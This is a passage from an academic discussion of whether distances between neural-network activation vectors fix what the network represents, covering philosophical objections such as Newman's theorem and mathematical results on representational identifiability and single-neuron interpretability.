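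Laakso and Cottrell's reply also depends on two assumptions. The first, which they take from Churchland, is that distances between activation vectors capture content. Their experiment shows how to compare contents if this is true, but it can't establish that assumption. The second is that the points carry labels. Laakso and Cottrell know which colour sample each point stands for because they know which sample produced it, so their method relies on information from outside the two geometries to match points to items.

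By 1998 Churchland had revised his theory so that a point gets its content both from its position relative to other meaningful points and from its causal relations to stable features of the environment. This makes the theory more plausible, but it also revives Fodor and Lepore's question of why causal relations alone couldn't determine content.

### Different histories

Francisco Calvo Garzón noticed that Laakso and Cottrell had left out another part of Fodor and Lepore's challenge, which concerns "collateral information". This is Fodor and Lepore's term for what each person happens to know about something. A dog breeder has met hundreds of dogs and a neighbour may have met only a few, yet both can recognise a dog and talk about dogs with each other. Laakso and Cottrell's networks had different encodings and sizes, but they all learned from the same set of colour samples.

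Calvo Garzón suggests comparing networks that learn the same skill from different examples, and describes a network that adds two numbers, each between 0 and 0.5 in steps of 0.1. A network can learn to add all 36 possible pairs from five examples, if these are spread over the range from 0 + 0 to 0.5 + 0.5. Another network might learn from fourteen examples, twelve of which have sums between 0.2 and 0.4. Calvo Garzón predicts that even if both networks end up adding correctly, the distances in their hidden layers will correlate weakly. If so, two networks could share a concept in practice and still fail Laakso and Cottrell's test for sharing it. In *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, Calvo Garzón (2003) again argues that the colour experiment does not answer this part of the challenge.

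The thesis gives no results for such networks, so the low correlation is only a prediction. It could well be wrong for some tasks, because there may be so few ways for a network to do them that the examples hardly matter. Still, Calvo Garzón is right that the colour experiment couldn't have revealed the problem.

Calvo Garzón's other argument would apply even if every correlation were perfect. It adapts Quine's story of a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The linguist translates the word as "rabbit", but an undetached rabbit part is present whenever a rabbit is, so a translation that mentions rabbit parts can also fit everything the speakers do.

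In Calvo Garzón's version, the odd translation of "gavagai" is "99 per cent undetached rabbit part", and the word for a cat is translated in the same way. The thought experiment involves three networks, one trained on the speakers' own sentences, one on ordinary English translations and one on the odd translations. "White" relates to "rabbit" just as it relates to "cat" in ordinary English, and the odd translations preserve this parallel because they change both nouns in the same way. Calvo Garzón therefore expects both English networks to match the first network equally well, which would leave no reason to prefer either translation. Causal links with the environment don't help, because whenever a rabbit is there to cause something, 99 per cent of a rabbit is there too.

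Churchland replied in conversation that the odd network would need extra vocabulary for fractions and parts, which should show in its geometry. Calvo Garzón answers that any full language includes this vocabulary anyway. This case, too, remains a thought experiment in the thesis, but it separates the question of what a whole structure is about from the question of whether two structures match.

### Newman's objection

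Newman had raised the same question about the whole of physics. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know the physical world only through its effects on our perceptions. If similar causes have similar effects, then the relations among our perceptions mirror the relations among their causes. Russell concluded that we can infer the structure of the physical world but nothing else about it. He defined the structure of a relation as what it shares with every relation that can be matched to it item for item.

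Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, sets out Newman's objection to Russell and a proof of the theorem behind it. Russell's claim amounts to saying that some relation among physical things has a certain structure. Newman pointed out that this is true of any collection with enough members, whatever they are.

The proof takes only a few steps. Let *U* be a set of items with a relation *R* among them, and let *V* be any other set with at least as many members. Pair each item *a* in *U* with a different member of *V*, called *r*(*a*). Now define a new relation *R*′ on *V* by this rule:

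*R*′ holds between *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) exactly when *R* holds between *a* and *b*.

*R*′ has the same structure as *R* by definition. The same procedure works for relations among three or more items and for any number of relations at once. So if we are told only that a collection has a certain structure under some relation or other, we learn only that it has enough members.

In network A of the toy case, the relation "lies within a distance of 2" links the dog with the cat and leaves out the car. We can match this structure exactly using a spoon, Lake Geneva and the number 7. We pair the dog with the spoon, the cat with the lake and the car with the number, then define a relation that holds only between the spoon and the lake.

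We could also have linked the spoon with the number, or the lake with the number. Three items form three pairs, so there are eight ways to choose which pairs to link, and three of the eight link exactly one pair. These three relations exist for any three objects. Using the exact distances doesn't help, because we can define a separate relation for each pair, one matched to the distance 1, one to 3 and one to 3.16. Saying that network A matches the structure of some domain therefore rules out only domains with fewer than three members.

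Russell wrote to Newman and conceded the point. Newman thought a statement about structure could be informative only if it named the relation. For example, the claim that the spoon is heavier than the lake is false but not trivial, while the claim that some relation links the spoon and the lake but not the number is trivial.

Newman's objection has limited force against relational readings of networks. Shepard and Chipman reported that people's judgments about US states matched a specific relation, the similarity of the states' shapes, and this could have turned out false. But they chose that relation themselves. Newman's theorem doesn't count against finding a match with a named relation. It counts against the idea that a pattern of distances could determine what it represents without anyone or anything selecting the relation.

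### Natural relations

One reply to Newman is to count only natural relations, such as being heavier or being more similar in colour, and exclude relations that are just lists of pairs. Newman anticipated this reply, and called a relation "fictitious" if its only property is that it holds between the objects it holds between. He argued that Russell couldn't use the distinction because someone who knows only the structure of the world can't tell which relations are real and which are fictitious. Newman also considered counting only important relations, but rejected this because Russell would have had to treat importance as a basic, unanalysable quality of the world.

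Someone interpreting a neural network is in a better position than Russell because they can look at colours and weigh spoons, and so can often tell a real relation from an arbitrary list. Restricting the relations to natural ones would rule out the spoon, the lake and the number.

It would not rule out everything, because several real relations can share a structure. Votsis adapts an example of Newman's in which some people in a group know each other. If someone paints a line between every two people who are acquainted, then "is acquainted with" and "is joined by a line to" hold between the same pairs of people, but they are still different relations, and neither is just a list of pairs. A network whose activations match one relation will match the other equally well. The same would be true of colours and the use of colour words if their patterns were identical.

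Votsis instead defends structural knowledge by comparing it to counting. Someone who counts piles of 133 and 123 objects and finds 256 altogether has learned something about the objects, even though arithmetic alone gives the same total. Likewise, set theory guarantees that a collection has relations with every possible structure, but we learn by observation which structures the observed relations have. Votsis also accepts that structure cannot pick out a single relation, but denies that anything else can. We need a background theory to say which relation we mean, and the words of that theory raise the same problem.

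Votsis gives a good defence of the claim that structure is informative, but abandons the claim that structure determines content. The defence also depends on Russell's assumption that relations among unobserved causes mirror relations among observations, which Votsis calls questionable.

### Requiring the system to use the match

Like Williams, most philosophers who base representation on structure today require exploitation, meaning that the system must succeed because it uses the structural match. This requirement gives a reason to prefer one matching relation over another, whatever the interpreter's interests. A rat's brain may match countless arbitrary relations, but only some of these matches help the rat get home.

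The usual example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell fires mainly when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for nearby places tend to activate each other. Shea's *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure* describes how a rat may use these connections to plan a route before it moves. Chains of cells fire in the order the rat would pass through their places, and the rat picks the shortest chain. When one cell activates another, this represents that their places are near each other, so the relation between the cells is itself part of the representation.

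Shea contrasts this with the waggle dance, which a honeybee uses to tell other bees where nectar is. The more waggles, the further away the nectar, so similar dances represent similar distances. But the other bees respond only to the number of waggles in the dance they are watching, so the similarity between dances doesn't affect what they do. Shea calls such a set of signals "organised", and denies that the relation between two of them represents anything.

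The difference matters for readings based on activation vectors. Similar vectors may stand for similar things in the way that similar bee dances do. A dissimilarity matrix would then describe the code accurately, even though the network never uses the distances in the matrix. Shea still thinks this kind of organisation is useful. For example, if the firing rates of two neurons stand for two quantities and a third neuron adds the rates, the third neuron's rate stands for the sum. But this works because each rate has the right value, and no part of the circuit needs to register how far apart two rates are.

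Williams applies the requirement of exploitation to language models and divides it into two conditions. The first, causal sensitivity, requires later processing to respond to the internal relation. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, and the differences might happen to match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them. The second, success relevance, requires the system's performance to depend on how closely the internal relation matches the external one. Distances between activation vectors in a frog's brain might, by chance, match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responded to the distances between its activation vectors, the asteroids would not explain how the frog catches flies.

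Williams finds some evidence of causal sensitivity in a study of language models by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. When a model answered a question about the capital of Poland, a step in its processing added a vector to its activations, which changed its likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was about to output "China", the output shifted towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. The study suggests that models respond to some differences between vectors, but it gives little evidence about whether they respond to distances in general.

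### Models that have only text

It is harder to show that a match with the world is relevant to a model's success when the model takes in and produces only text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a model to an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two desert islands. The octopus learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts even though it has never encountered one. If a text-only model succeeds just by producing the right text, a match with coconuts or countries seems irrelevant to its success.

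Williams replies that this depends on the model's task, which is determined by its training. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people are likely to write. In the first stage of training, the training algorithm adjusts the weights according to the next word in existing text, so the task is prediction. Many models then go through further training in which people rate their answers, partly for honesty. According to Williams, this also gives those models the task of producing answers that fit the facts.

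A model that only predicts text may still do so by using a match between its activations and the world. To continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the real capitals and then introduce mistakes, or it might rely directly on which words tend to occur together. Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. People often mention Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos, although neither city is the capital. A researcher could adjust the model's activations to match either the real capitals or these common word pairs more closely, and see which change improves performance more. For a model trained only on prediction, better performance would mean more probable text, not more accurate geography.

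Williams turns a dispute about what text-only models could represent into a question about particular models. The argument depends on the view that training history determines a model's task, which not every theorist of representation accepts. It also does not show that any model actually uses a match with the world.

### Doubts about exploitation

The word "exploit" covers very different cases. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, distinguishes five readings, each stricter than the one before.

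| What the system must do | An example that qualifies |
|---|---|
| Succeed because a match ensures that each of its states occurs at the right time | A cell in a cricket's ear that fires when a bat is near |
| Also rely on a match between relations among its states and relations among things | A bee that has learned to link yellow with nectar |
| Also contain a part that responds to the relation among its states | Neurons that fire in step to mark features of one object |
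| Also perform several kinds of mathematical operation on its states | An insect that compares a remembered view with the present one to find food |
| Also use its states when the things they stand for are not affecting it | A rat that plans a route with its place cells |

Artiga applies a test that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, and also Shea, suggested. If a closer match between relations makes success more likely, and a looser match makes it less likely, this is evidence that the system uses the match. The cricket's cell fails this test. Suppose it normally fires 50 times faster when it detects ultrasound, and an injection raises this to 100 times. The relation between its two states would change, but the cricket would still escape from bats as well as before.

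The bee passes. If a child paints the garden flowers pink, the bees will learn to link pink with nectar and will do badly once the paint is gone. Bees that learned from sunflowers will do better, because the link they learned matches a lasting connection between yellow flowers and nectar.

According to Artiga, lenient readings of structural theories count very simple mechanisms as representations, though few people would call them clear cases. Strict readings exclude these mechanisms, but then the added requirement, rather than the structural match, may explain why the remaining cases count as representation. For example, a rat that plans a route is a convincing case because it can deal with places it isn't currently in, and its use of a structural match may not be what makes the case convincing. Artiga also doubts that the added features naturally occur together.

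These doubts concern what makes a state a representation, and Artiga expressly sets aside theories of what determines its content. Exploitation could be a poor definition of representation and still be a good way to choose between two candidate contents. But a researcher who says that a network exploits a correspondence needs to say in which sense. Artiga notes that Churchland and others have shown that networks have internal structures that match their domains and that the networks do useful things. On the second sense, they would also have to show that the network does worse when someone weakens the match between relations and changes nothing else.

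### Error and the disjunction problem

A theory of content also has to allow for mistakes. Suppose an activation pattern occurs when a network is shown a dog, and occasionally when it is shown a horse in bad light. We would like to say that the pattern means *dog* and that the network has mistaken the horse for one. But if the pattern means whatever causes it, it means *dog or horse in bad light*, and the network has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. A related difficulty is explaining why the pattern means the dog rather than another link in the chain of causes, such as the light the dog reflects or the image that light forms.

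In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) use this problem against researchers who draw conclusions about reality from high similarity scores. Their main target is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that different AI models are converging on a shared picture of the world. They argue that a similarity score can show that two models organize their inputs alike, but not what any state in either model is about. Two networks that both grouped badly lit horses with dogs would get the same high score whether both had a concept of a dog and made the same mistake, or both had a concept that covered dogs and badly lit horses.

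Landau and Keren look for a solution in theories that tie content to function. In these theories, a state represents whatever its function is to respond to, and it misrepresents when it fails to perform that function. A state can get its function from evolution or, on Shea's account, from learning from feedback. Landau and Keren also stress the parts of a system that later use the state, and they recommend that researchers study how each component of a model contributes to a task instead of only comparing activations.

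Function rules out some unwanted contents. Williams, following Shea, gives the example of a frog that snaps at small black moving things. Frogs kept this habit because the things were usually flies, or at least nutritious, not because they were small and black. So the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. But "flies" and "nutritious objects" are different contents, and the frog's history seems to support both. The same goes for a rabbit and 99 per cent of a rabbit, since any training that rewards a network for detecting one also rewards it for detecting the other. Human ratings are similarly limited, because people can reward only the answers they believe to be true. Where the raters are wrong, their ratings will favour a common belief over the facts.

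### History and community

If a state's function depends on its history, then two systems with identical structures can differ in content. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact copy of a person. This Swampman has the same brain structure and behavior as the person, but neither evolution nor learning has shaped it. Theories that base content on evolution imply that its states are not about anything. On Shea's theory, the states have no settled content at first but can acquire it as Swampman learns from its successes and failures.

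The example is less fanciful for neural networks. Suppose someone set a network's weights at random and they happened to match those of a trained network. Every distance between activation vectors would be the same in both networks. On a historical theory, only the trained network's states would have content. No similarity measure could detect this difference, because such measures use only the activations.

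Externalists go further in separating content from internal structure, holding that what a state is about depends partly on facts outside the system. Philosophers such as Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who apply this view to AI, point to a system's history and to the community whose words it uses. Mandelkern and Linzen make a similar externalist proposal when they suggest that a language model inherits reference from the people who wrote its training text. If they are right, the word "Andromeda" could refer to the same galaxy in two models even if the distances between their activations have little in common. Churchland would also lose his original reason for appealing to similarity, since a breeder and a neighbour could both mean *dog* however differently they think of dogs.

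Externalism has a weakness as a guide to interpreting activations, because most activation vectors in a hidden layer are not words. A community can supply the reference of a word that a model prints, but nobody has used these vectors to talk about anything. To say what such a vector is about, an externalist needs to link it to public words or things, and exploitation is one candidate for the link. So an externalist about language can still use relational evidence to find out how a model groups dogs, cats and cars, even though the grouping does not determine what the words refer to.

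Philosophical argument has settled that a pattern of relations cannot fix its own subject matter without some further constraint, because Newman's theorem applies to activation vectors as it does to everything else. Experiments are needed to establish whether a given network responds to the distances between its activations, and whether networks with different training examples arrive at similar distances. Experiments wouldn't resolve the disagreement over Swampman, since everyone agrees on how it would behave and what a scan of its brain would show. Churchland, and Laakso and Cottrell, also assumed that the distances between activation vectors are facts about the network. Whether a network's outputs determine those distances can be settled mathematically.

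## Theorems on which relations a network's behaviour fixes

Stretching a single unit, as in the toy case, is only one of many changes that alter the distances between activation vectors and leave every output the same. Suppose a hidden layer produces the activation vector *h*, and the next step multiplies it by a matrix of weights *W*. Take any invertible matrix *D*, which is a linear change that another matrix, *D*⁻¹, can undo. If we replace *h* by *Dh* and *W* by *WD*⁻¹, the next step computes

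(*WD*⁻¹)(*Dh*) = *Wh*,

which is what it computed before, so no output changes. But the inner product of two activation vectors *u* and *v* changes from *u*ᵀ*v* to

(*Du*)ᵀ(*Dv*) = *u*ᵀ(*D*ᵀ*D*)*v*,

where ᵀ means that rows and columns trade places. Distances and angles depend on inner products, so they generally change too, unless *D* only rotates or reflects. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, points out that we could equally leave the vectors alone and measure them with a different metric, *D*ᵀ*D*. Cain calls this a gauge freedom, a physicists' term for a choice of description that affects nothing measurable.

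The earlier example of the dog, cat, car and bus shows how this can change a relational reading. Network A represents them as (0, 0), (1, 0), (4, 0) and (4, 2). In network B, *D* triples the second unit's activation, which moves the bus to (4, 6), and *D*ᵀ*D* multiplies that unit's contribution to every squared distance by nine. If A has an output unit with weights (1, 3) and B has one with weights (1, 1), both networks output 0 for the dog, 1 for the cat, 4 for the car and 10 for the bus. Although the two networks behave identically, the car's nearest neighbour is the bus in A and the cat in B, so reading meaning from these distances leads to opposite conclusions about whether a car is more like a bus or a cat.

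When a network has only one output, its activations can vary even more without changing its behaviour. Moving A's dog from (0, 0) to (3, −1) leaves its output at 0, because 3 + 3 × (−1) = 0, but the dog's nearest neighbour is now the car. No linear map could have made this change, because the dog, cat and car were on a straight line before the move and aren't after it. A network with more outputs allows fewer such changes.

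### Models that output probabilities

Language models and most classifiers end with a step called softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Let *f*(*x*) be the last hidden activation vector for the input *x*, and let *g*(*y*) be the weights that the model holds for a possible answer *y*, such as a label or the next token. The score for *y* is the inner product of the two, and its probability is

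p(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*′)),

where the sum runs over all the possible answers *y*′.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, build on a theorem about such models that earlier researchers had proved. It needs a diversity condition. If the hidden layer has *M* units, pick a reference answer *y*₀. There must be *M* other answers whose differences *g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀) are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the rest. The same must hold for the activation vectors of *M* inputs, measured from a reference input. The theorem of linear identifiability then states that if another model with *M* units assigns the same probability to every answer for every input, a single invertible matrix *A* links the two representations:

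*f*(*x*) = *A f*′(*x*) for every input *x*.

The proof is short. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities removes the sum in the softmax formula:

log p(*y* | *x*) − log p(*y*₀ | *x*) = *f*(*x*)·(*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀)).

The left side is the same in both models, so the right side must be too. *M* independent answers give *M* equations for the *M* numbers in *f*(*x*). These equations have exactly one solution, which depends linearly on *f*′(*x*). The coefficients depend only on the answers, so the same matrix maps *f*′(*x*) to *f*(*x*) for every input.

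A language model can easily satisfy the diversity condition. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens, many times the number of units in its hidden layers. But a classifier with ten labels and 500 hidden units fails the condition because it has at most nine independent differences. Its activation vectors can move in any direction that does not affect the scores, as in the dog example above. Nielsen and colleagues note that a weaker version of the theorem holds for such models, and that nobody has a corresponding theorem for earlier layers, where many interpretability researchers look.

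### What survives a linear change

If a weighted sum of units predicts some property from *h*, an adjusted weighted sum predicts it equally well from *Dh*. So a property that is linearly readable in one network is linearly readable in every equivalent network. Parallel steps also stay parallel, and if the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen", the two are still equal after any linear change. Vectors that fill a plane still fill a plane, and a point a quarter of the way between two others stays a quarter of the way between them, as the cat does between the dog and the car in A and B.

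Angles, distances and neighbours can differ between equivalent versions of a network. This is awkward for Churchland's theory, which relies on closeness, though a relational theory could rely on parallel steps instead. Of the five similarity scores for A and B, only CCA is the same for every equivalent version of a network. CKA is only 0.78 for A and B, so Cain overstates how well it approximates a coordinate-independent measure by grouping it with CCA.

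Kornblith and colleagues proved that measures unaffected by every invertible linear change stop working once a layer has as many units as there are inputs. The activation vectors are then usually linearly independent, so some linear map sends each of them to the corresponding vector in any other network of the same size, trained or untrained. If those vectors are also independent, we can choose a map that is invertible. With the 62 images in Lin and Kriegeskorte's brain scans, such a measure could not distinguish between any two layers of 62 or more units.

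This is consistent with the identifiability theorem, which concerns all possible inputs. When there are many more inputs than units, a linear match between two networks is a substantial finding. But a researcher with few inputs has to choose between a measure that can't distinguish networks and one that depends on relations the outputs don't determine.

Kornblith and colleagues preferred to ignore only rotations and uniform scaling, partly because other linear changes affect training. Suppose a unit becomes ten times as active and its outgoing weight shrinks to a tenth. The output is the same, but the error now changes ten times as fast with that weight, so a training step moves the weight ten times as far. Since the unit is also ten times as active, the step changes the output a hundred times as much. The rescaled network would therefore learn differently from the next example. Whether the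 unit's scale counts as a fact about the network depends on whether "behaviour" includes how the network would learn.

### Nearly identical outputs

Two separately trained networks never produce exactly the same probabilities, so the theorem is useful only if nearly equal probabilities imply nearly linear representations. Nielsen and colleagues proved that they don't, if one measures closeness in the usual way. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages, over inputs, the quantity

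Σ p(*y* | *x*) log [p(*y* | *x*) / p′(*y* | *x*)],

where p and p′ are the probabilities in the two models and the sum runs over the answers. It is zero only when the models agree completely. However small a divergence one demands, there are two models that achieve it and whose representations no linear map relates.

The construction works by permuting clusters. For example, one model has two hidden units and five labels, whose weight vectors *g*(*y*) are spaced evenly around a circle in the order cat, dog, horse, ship, truck. The activation vector for each picture lies close to the weight vector of its correct label. A second model uses the same five positions in the order cat, ship, dog, truck, horse, and each cluster of pictures moves with its label. A linear map of the plane is determined by where it sends two independent vectors, so a map that matches up the cat and dog clusters sends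 the other three to the wrong places.

Both models still give the right answers. If we make all the weight vectors longer without changing the activations, both models become more confident. The probabilities of the wrong labels shrink towards zero, and so does the KL divergence between them. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, lengthening the weight vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the two representations never rose above 0.001.

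The divergence can be so small because it weights each answer by its probability. Suppose one model, shown a picture of a cat, gives "dog" a probability of one in a million and "ship" one in a billion, while the other model swaps the two. The ratio of these probabilities differs by a factor of a million between the models, yet this adds less than 0.00001 to the divergence. The geometry differs greatly because the positions of the clusters depend on these ratios. So when every input has one correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training score and still have unrelated representations.

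Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar permutation in image classifiers they trained with only two units in the last hidden layer. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one classifier, and between the cars and the horses in another. The two classifiers had almost the same loss on test images, but the divergence between them was about 1.1, which is not small. So this pair shows that clusters can change places between training runs, but not that they do so between models with nearly equal probabilities.

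Closeness does carry over to representations under a stricter distance, which Nielsen and colleagues call the log-likelihood variance distance. For each answer *y*, let *s*(*y*) be the standard deviation, over inputs, of log p(*y* | *x*) − log p(*y*₀ | *x*). The main component is the standard deviation, over inputs, of

log p(*y* | *x*) / *s*(*y*) − log p′(*y* | *x*) / *s*′(*y*),

taken for whichever answer makes it largest. Other components do the same for the reference answer, swap the roles of inputs and answers, and compare the values of *s*. If the total is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the two representations is at most 2*M*ε, on a scale where 0 means a match up to certain linear changes.

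This distance counts an absurd answer as heavily as a likely one, so it detects the difference between the permuted models. But the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2*M*). For the smallest GPT-2, with 768 units, ε must be below about 0.00065, even on tokens the model would almost never produce. The image classifiers had a distance of about 1.55, which is far too large for the bound to be informative even with two units. Larger networks may do better. On a simple artificial task, widening the networks from 16 to 256 units brought both their probabilities and their representations closer together, although the theorem doesn't explain why.

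### Limits that the architecture sets

So far *D* could be any invertible matrix inserted after the layer. But a trained network has to compute its activations with its own units, which rules out most choices of *D*. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. If the inputs to two ReLU units are (1, −1), their activations are (1, 0), and rotating these by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating the inputs first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating the incoming weights therefore does not rotate the activations.

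The only linear changes that pass through a ReLU layer unaltered are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. The tripling that turns A into B is one of these changes, so the network's behaviour does not fix the car's nearest neighbour. Softplus, log(1 + e^*z*), a smooth alternative to ReLU, rules out the tripling because tripling its input does not triple its output.

Normalisation narrows the freedom in a different way. Many language models divide each activation vector by its root mean square before using it, which gives all the vectors the same length. A rotation passes through this step unaltered, but a stretch does not, because it changes the vectors' lengths by different factors. For example, going from A to B makes the bus vector 1.6 times as long and leaves the car vector unchanged, so dividing by the length no longer has the same effect on both.

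Combining normalisation with the identifiability theorem gives a stronger result. Suppose two models produce identical probabilities, and *u* and *u*′ are their last activation vectors after normalisation. By the theorem, *u* = *Au*′. Since *u* and *u*′ have the same length for every input,

*u*′ᵀ(*A*ᵀ*A*)*u*′ = *u*′ᵀ*u*′.

If this holds for enough different inputs, *A*ᵀ*A* must be the identity, so *A* is a rotation or a reflection and preserves every distance. Three inputs in different directions are usually enough in a plane, and *M* units require *M*(*M* + 1)/2 inputs.

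Exactly equal probabilities therefore determine the distances in this one layer. But networks usually multiply each unit by a learned factor right after normalising, and moving those factors into the output weights would not change any probability. If a researcher records the vectors after the multiplication, or before the normalisation, the outputs do not determine the distances between them. The result also requires the probabilities to be exactly equal, and the permuted clusters show that nearly equal probabilities can guarantee little.

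### What training selects

Even when several networks give the same outputs, training may consistently produce one of them. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems about when this happens, each for a model simple enough to solve exactly.

Their Theorem 2 concerns a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input *x* to a shorter vector *Ex* and tries to rebuild the input as *WEx*. Replacing *E* by *VE* and *W* by *WV*⁻¹ leaves the reconstruction unchanged but alters the distances between compressed vectors through the matrix Ω = *V*ᵀ*V*, just as *D*ᵀ*D* did above. Shi and colleagues study gradient flow, which is idealised training with infinitely small steps. Gradient flow always changes *EE*ᵀ and *W*ᵀ*W* at the same rate, so their difference, *C*, keeps the value it had in the random starting weights.

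This difference decides how stretched the final representation is. An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which it stretches one of its own special directions. For each eigenvalue λ of *C*, the matrix Ω ends up with the eigenvalue

(λ + √(λ² + 4)) / 2.

If λ is 0, there is no stretch. A λ of 1.5 doubles squared distances in one direction, and a λ of −1.5 halves them. The stretch comes from the starting weights, so two runs with different random starting weights end with different distances, and more data doesn't remove the difference.

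Weight decay helps because it penalises large squared weights, so two networks with the same outputs can have different training scores. Tripling a unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by three usually changes the penalty, so minimising the penalty fixes the unit's scale. The activations can still be rotated, but rotation doesn't change the distances between them. Forcing the two halves of the autoencoder to share their weights has the same effect, and starting with very small weights has nearly the same effect.

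The stretch from A to B multiplies squared distances by a factor of between 1 and 9. By a corollary, an input must keep its nearest neighbour if its squared distance to the next-nearest input is more than nine times its squared distance to the nearest. In A, the dog's squared distances are 1 to the cat and 16 to the car, so the cat must remain its nearest neighbour. The car's squared distances are 4 to the bus and 9 to the cat, so its nearest neighbour could change, and in B it does.

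Shi and colleagues registered predictions in advance and tested them. In linear autoencoders without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours, distances or CKA within the chosen tolerances at any finite sample size. With weight decay, agreement was reliable from 4,096 training examples upwards. Image networks with a linear final stage followed the theory only in part. With weight decay, all 96 pairs agreed on distances and neighbours after training on 250,000 images. Without it, all 96 pairs still agreed on neighbours, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that they would not do so reliably. The corollary could guarantee matching neighbours for at most 4.7 per cent of the inputs, so real networks can evidently agree on neighbours for reasons that the theory leaves out.

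Theorem 3 is about the training objective. Contrastive learning trains a model to tell which items occur together, such as two views of one scene. The theorem assumes a simplified world in which the similarity of two items determines how often they occur together, and it compares two common objectives. Under the first, called InfoNCE, inner products come to match the logarithm of how much more often than chance two items co-occur. Under the second, the spectral contrastive loss, they match the ratio itself. If *d* is the squared distance between two items in the first model, then with enough data the squared distance in the second approaches

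2(1 − e^(−*d*/2*t*)),

where *t* is a constant called the temperature. With *t* = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. A pair that was twice as far apart as another by this measure is now only 1.4 times as far apart. The order of all the distances is the same in both models, so neighbour overlap and rank-based RSA would be perfect, but CKA stays below 1 however much data there is.

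Agreement on the order can take an enormous amount of data even in this simplified world. Shi and colleagues found that none of 96 pairs ordered all the distances among eight inputs identically after about 270 million examples, and 94 did after about 17 billion. The pattern disappeared in ordinary image networks. After 500,000 images, all 64 pairs of networks with different objectives disagreed even on neighbours. Bending one network's distances to fit the other's, which should have removed all of the remaining difference, typically removed 15 per cent. Theorem 3 proves that a change of objective can alter distances and preserve their order, but in these networks most of the difference had some other source. (The rest of the paper asks which relations existing models share.)

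### Hard tasks

A difficult task might have so few solutions that separately trained networks must match unit by unit. *Contravariance Theory* proves a version of this for networks of ReLU or softplus units. It calls a ReLU unit "used" if some inputs switch it on, others switch it off, and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. It defines a task's difficulty at a given layer as the fewest used units with which a network of that design can solve the task.

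Suppose a linear map, possibly with a constant shift, relates two networks' activations both at one layer and at the next. Then the share of the first network's units that match a unit in the second, up to scale, is at least the number of units the task requires divided by the number in the layer. If the task requires 80 units and the layer has 100, at least 80 per cent must match. This is because a ReLU unit's output bends sharply where its input crosses zero. The bend shows up in the next layer, and no linear map can smooth it out, so the second network must have a bend at the same place. Only a unit that switches on and off for the same inputs can produce it.

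A further theorem drops the assumption that the networks already match at adjacent layers. If they match linearly at the end and contain no redundant units, the match extends backwards through the earlier layers one at a time, except for an exceptional set of weights. How well this applies to trained networks depends on how close they are to having no redundant units. *Contravariance Theory* argues that they may be fairly close, since enlarging language models keeps improving their predictions, but acknowledges that nobody has measured this. Training might also favour the exceptional weights, although there is no obvious reason why it would.

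Even if two networks' units matched, their distances could still differ. If nine identical copies replace A's second unit, each with a ninth of the original's outgoing weight, the output is the same and every axis in the new network matches one in A. But squared distances along the second unit are nine times as large, exactly as in B, so the car is again closer to the cat than to the bus. *Contravariance Theory* accepts that unequal numbers of copies can make the dissimilarity matrices of two such networks arbitrarily different, and proposes removing the redundancy before comparing them. Its suggestion that the field stop searching for the right measure therefore applies only after that correction.

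Each block of a transformer, the design behind current language models, contains a small network of ordinary hidden units, usually called an MLP. The theorem singles out these units but no axes in the residual stream, the running sum of activations that each block reads and adds to. Two transformers might therefore match neuron by neuron inside their MLPs while their residual streams differ by a linear map.

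### Whether single neurons are special

If the axes of a layer were arbitrary, we would have no reason to expect a single unit to mean anything. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that many researchers had misread the evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units. The evidence that had seemed for years to support this conclusion included a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that, when a neuron's positive and negative activations are taken separately, about 90 per cent have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Some apparent mixtures had developed step by step, as in a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

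As Cammarata says, the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and on whether one includes weak activations. But other work supports the general claim. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for both a password-cracking tool and a book of the Bible, which seem unrelated, but it added the name "John" in both cases. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single or dominant role, though some have several unrelated roles.

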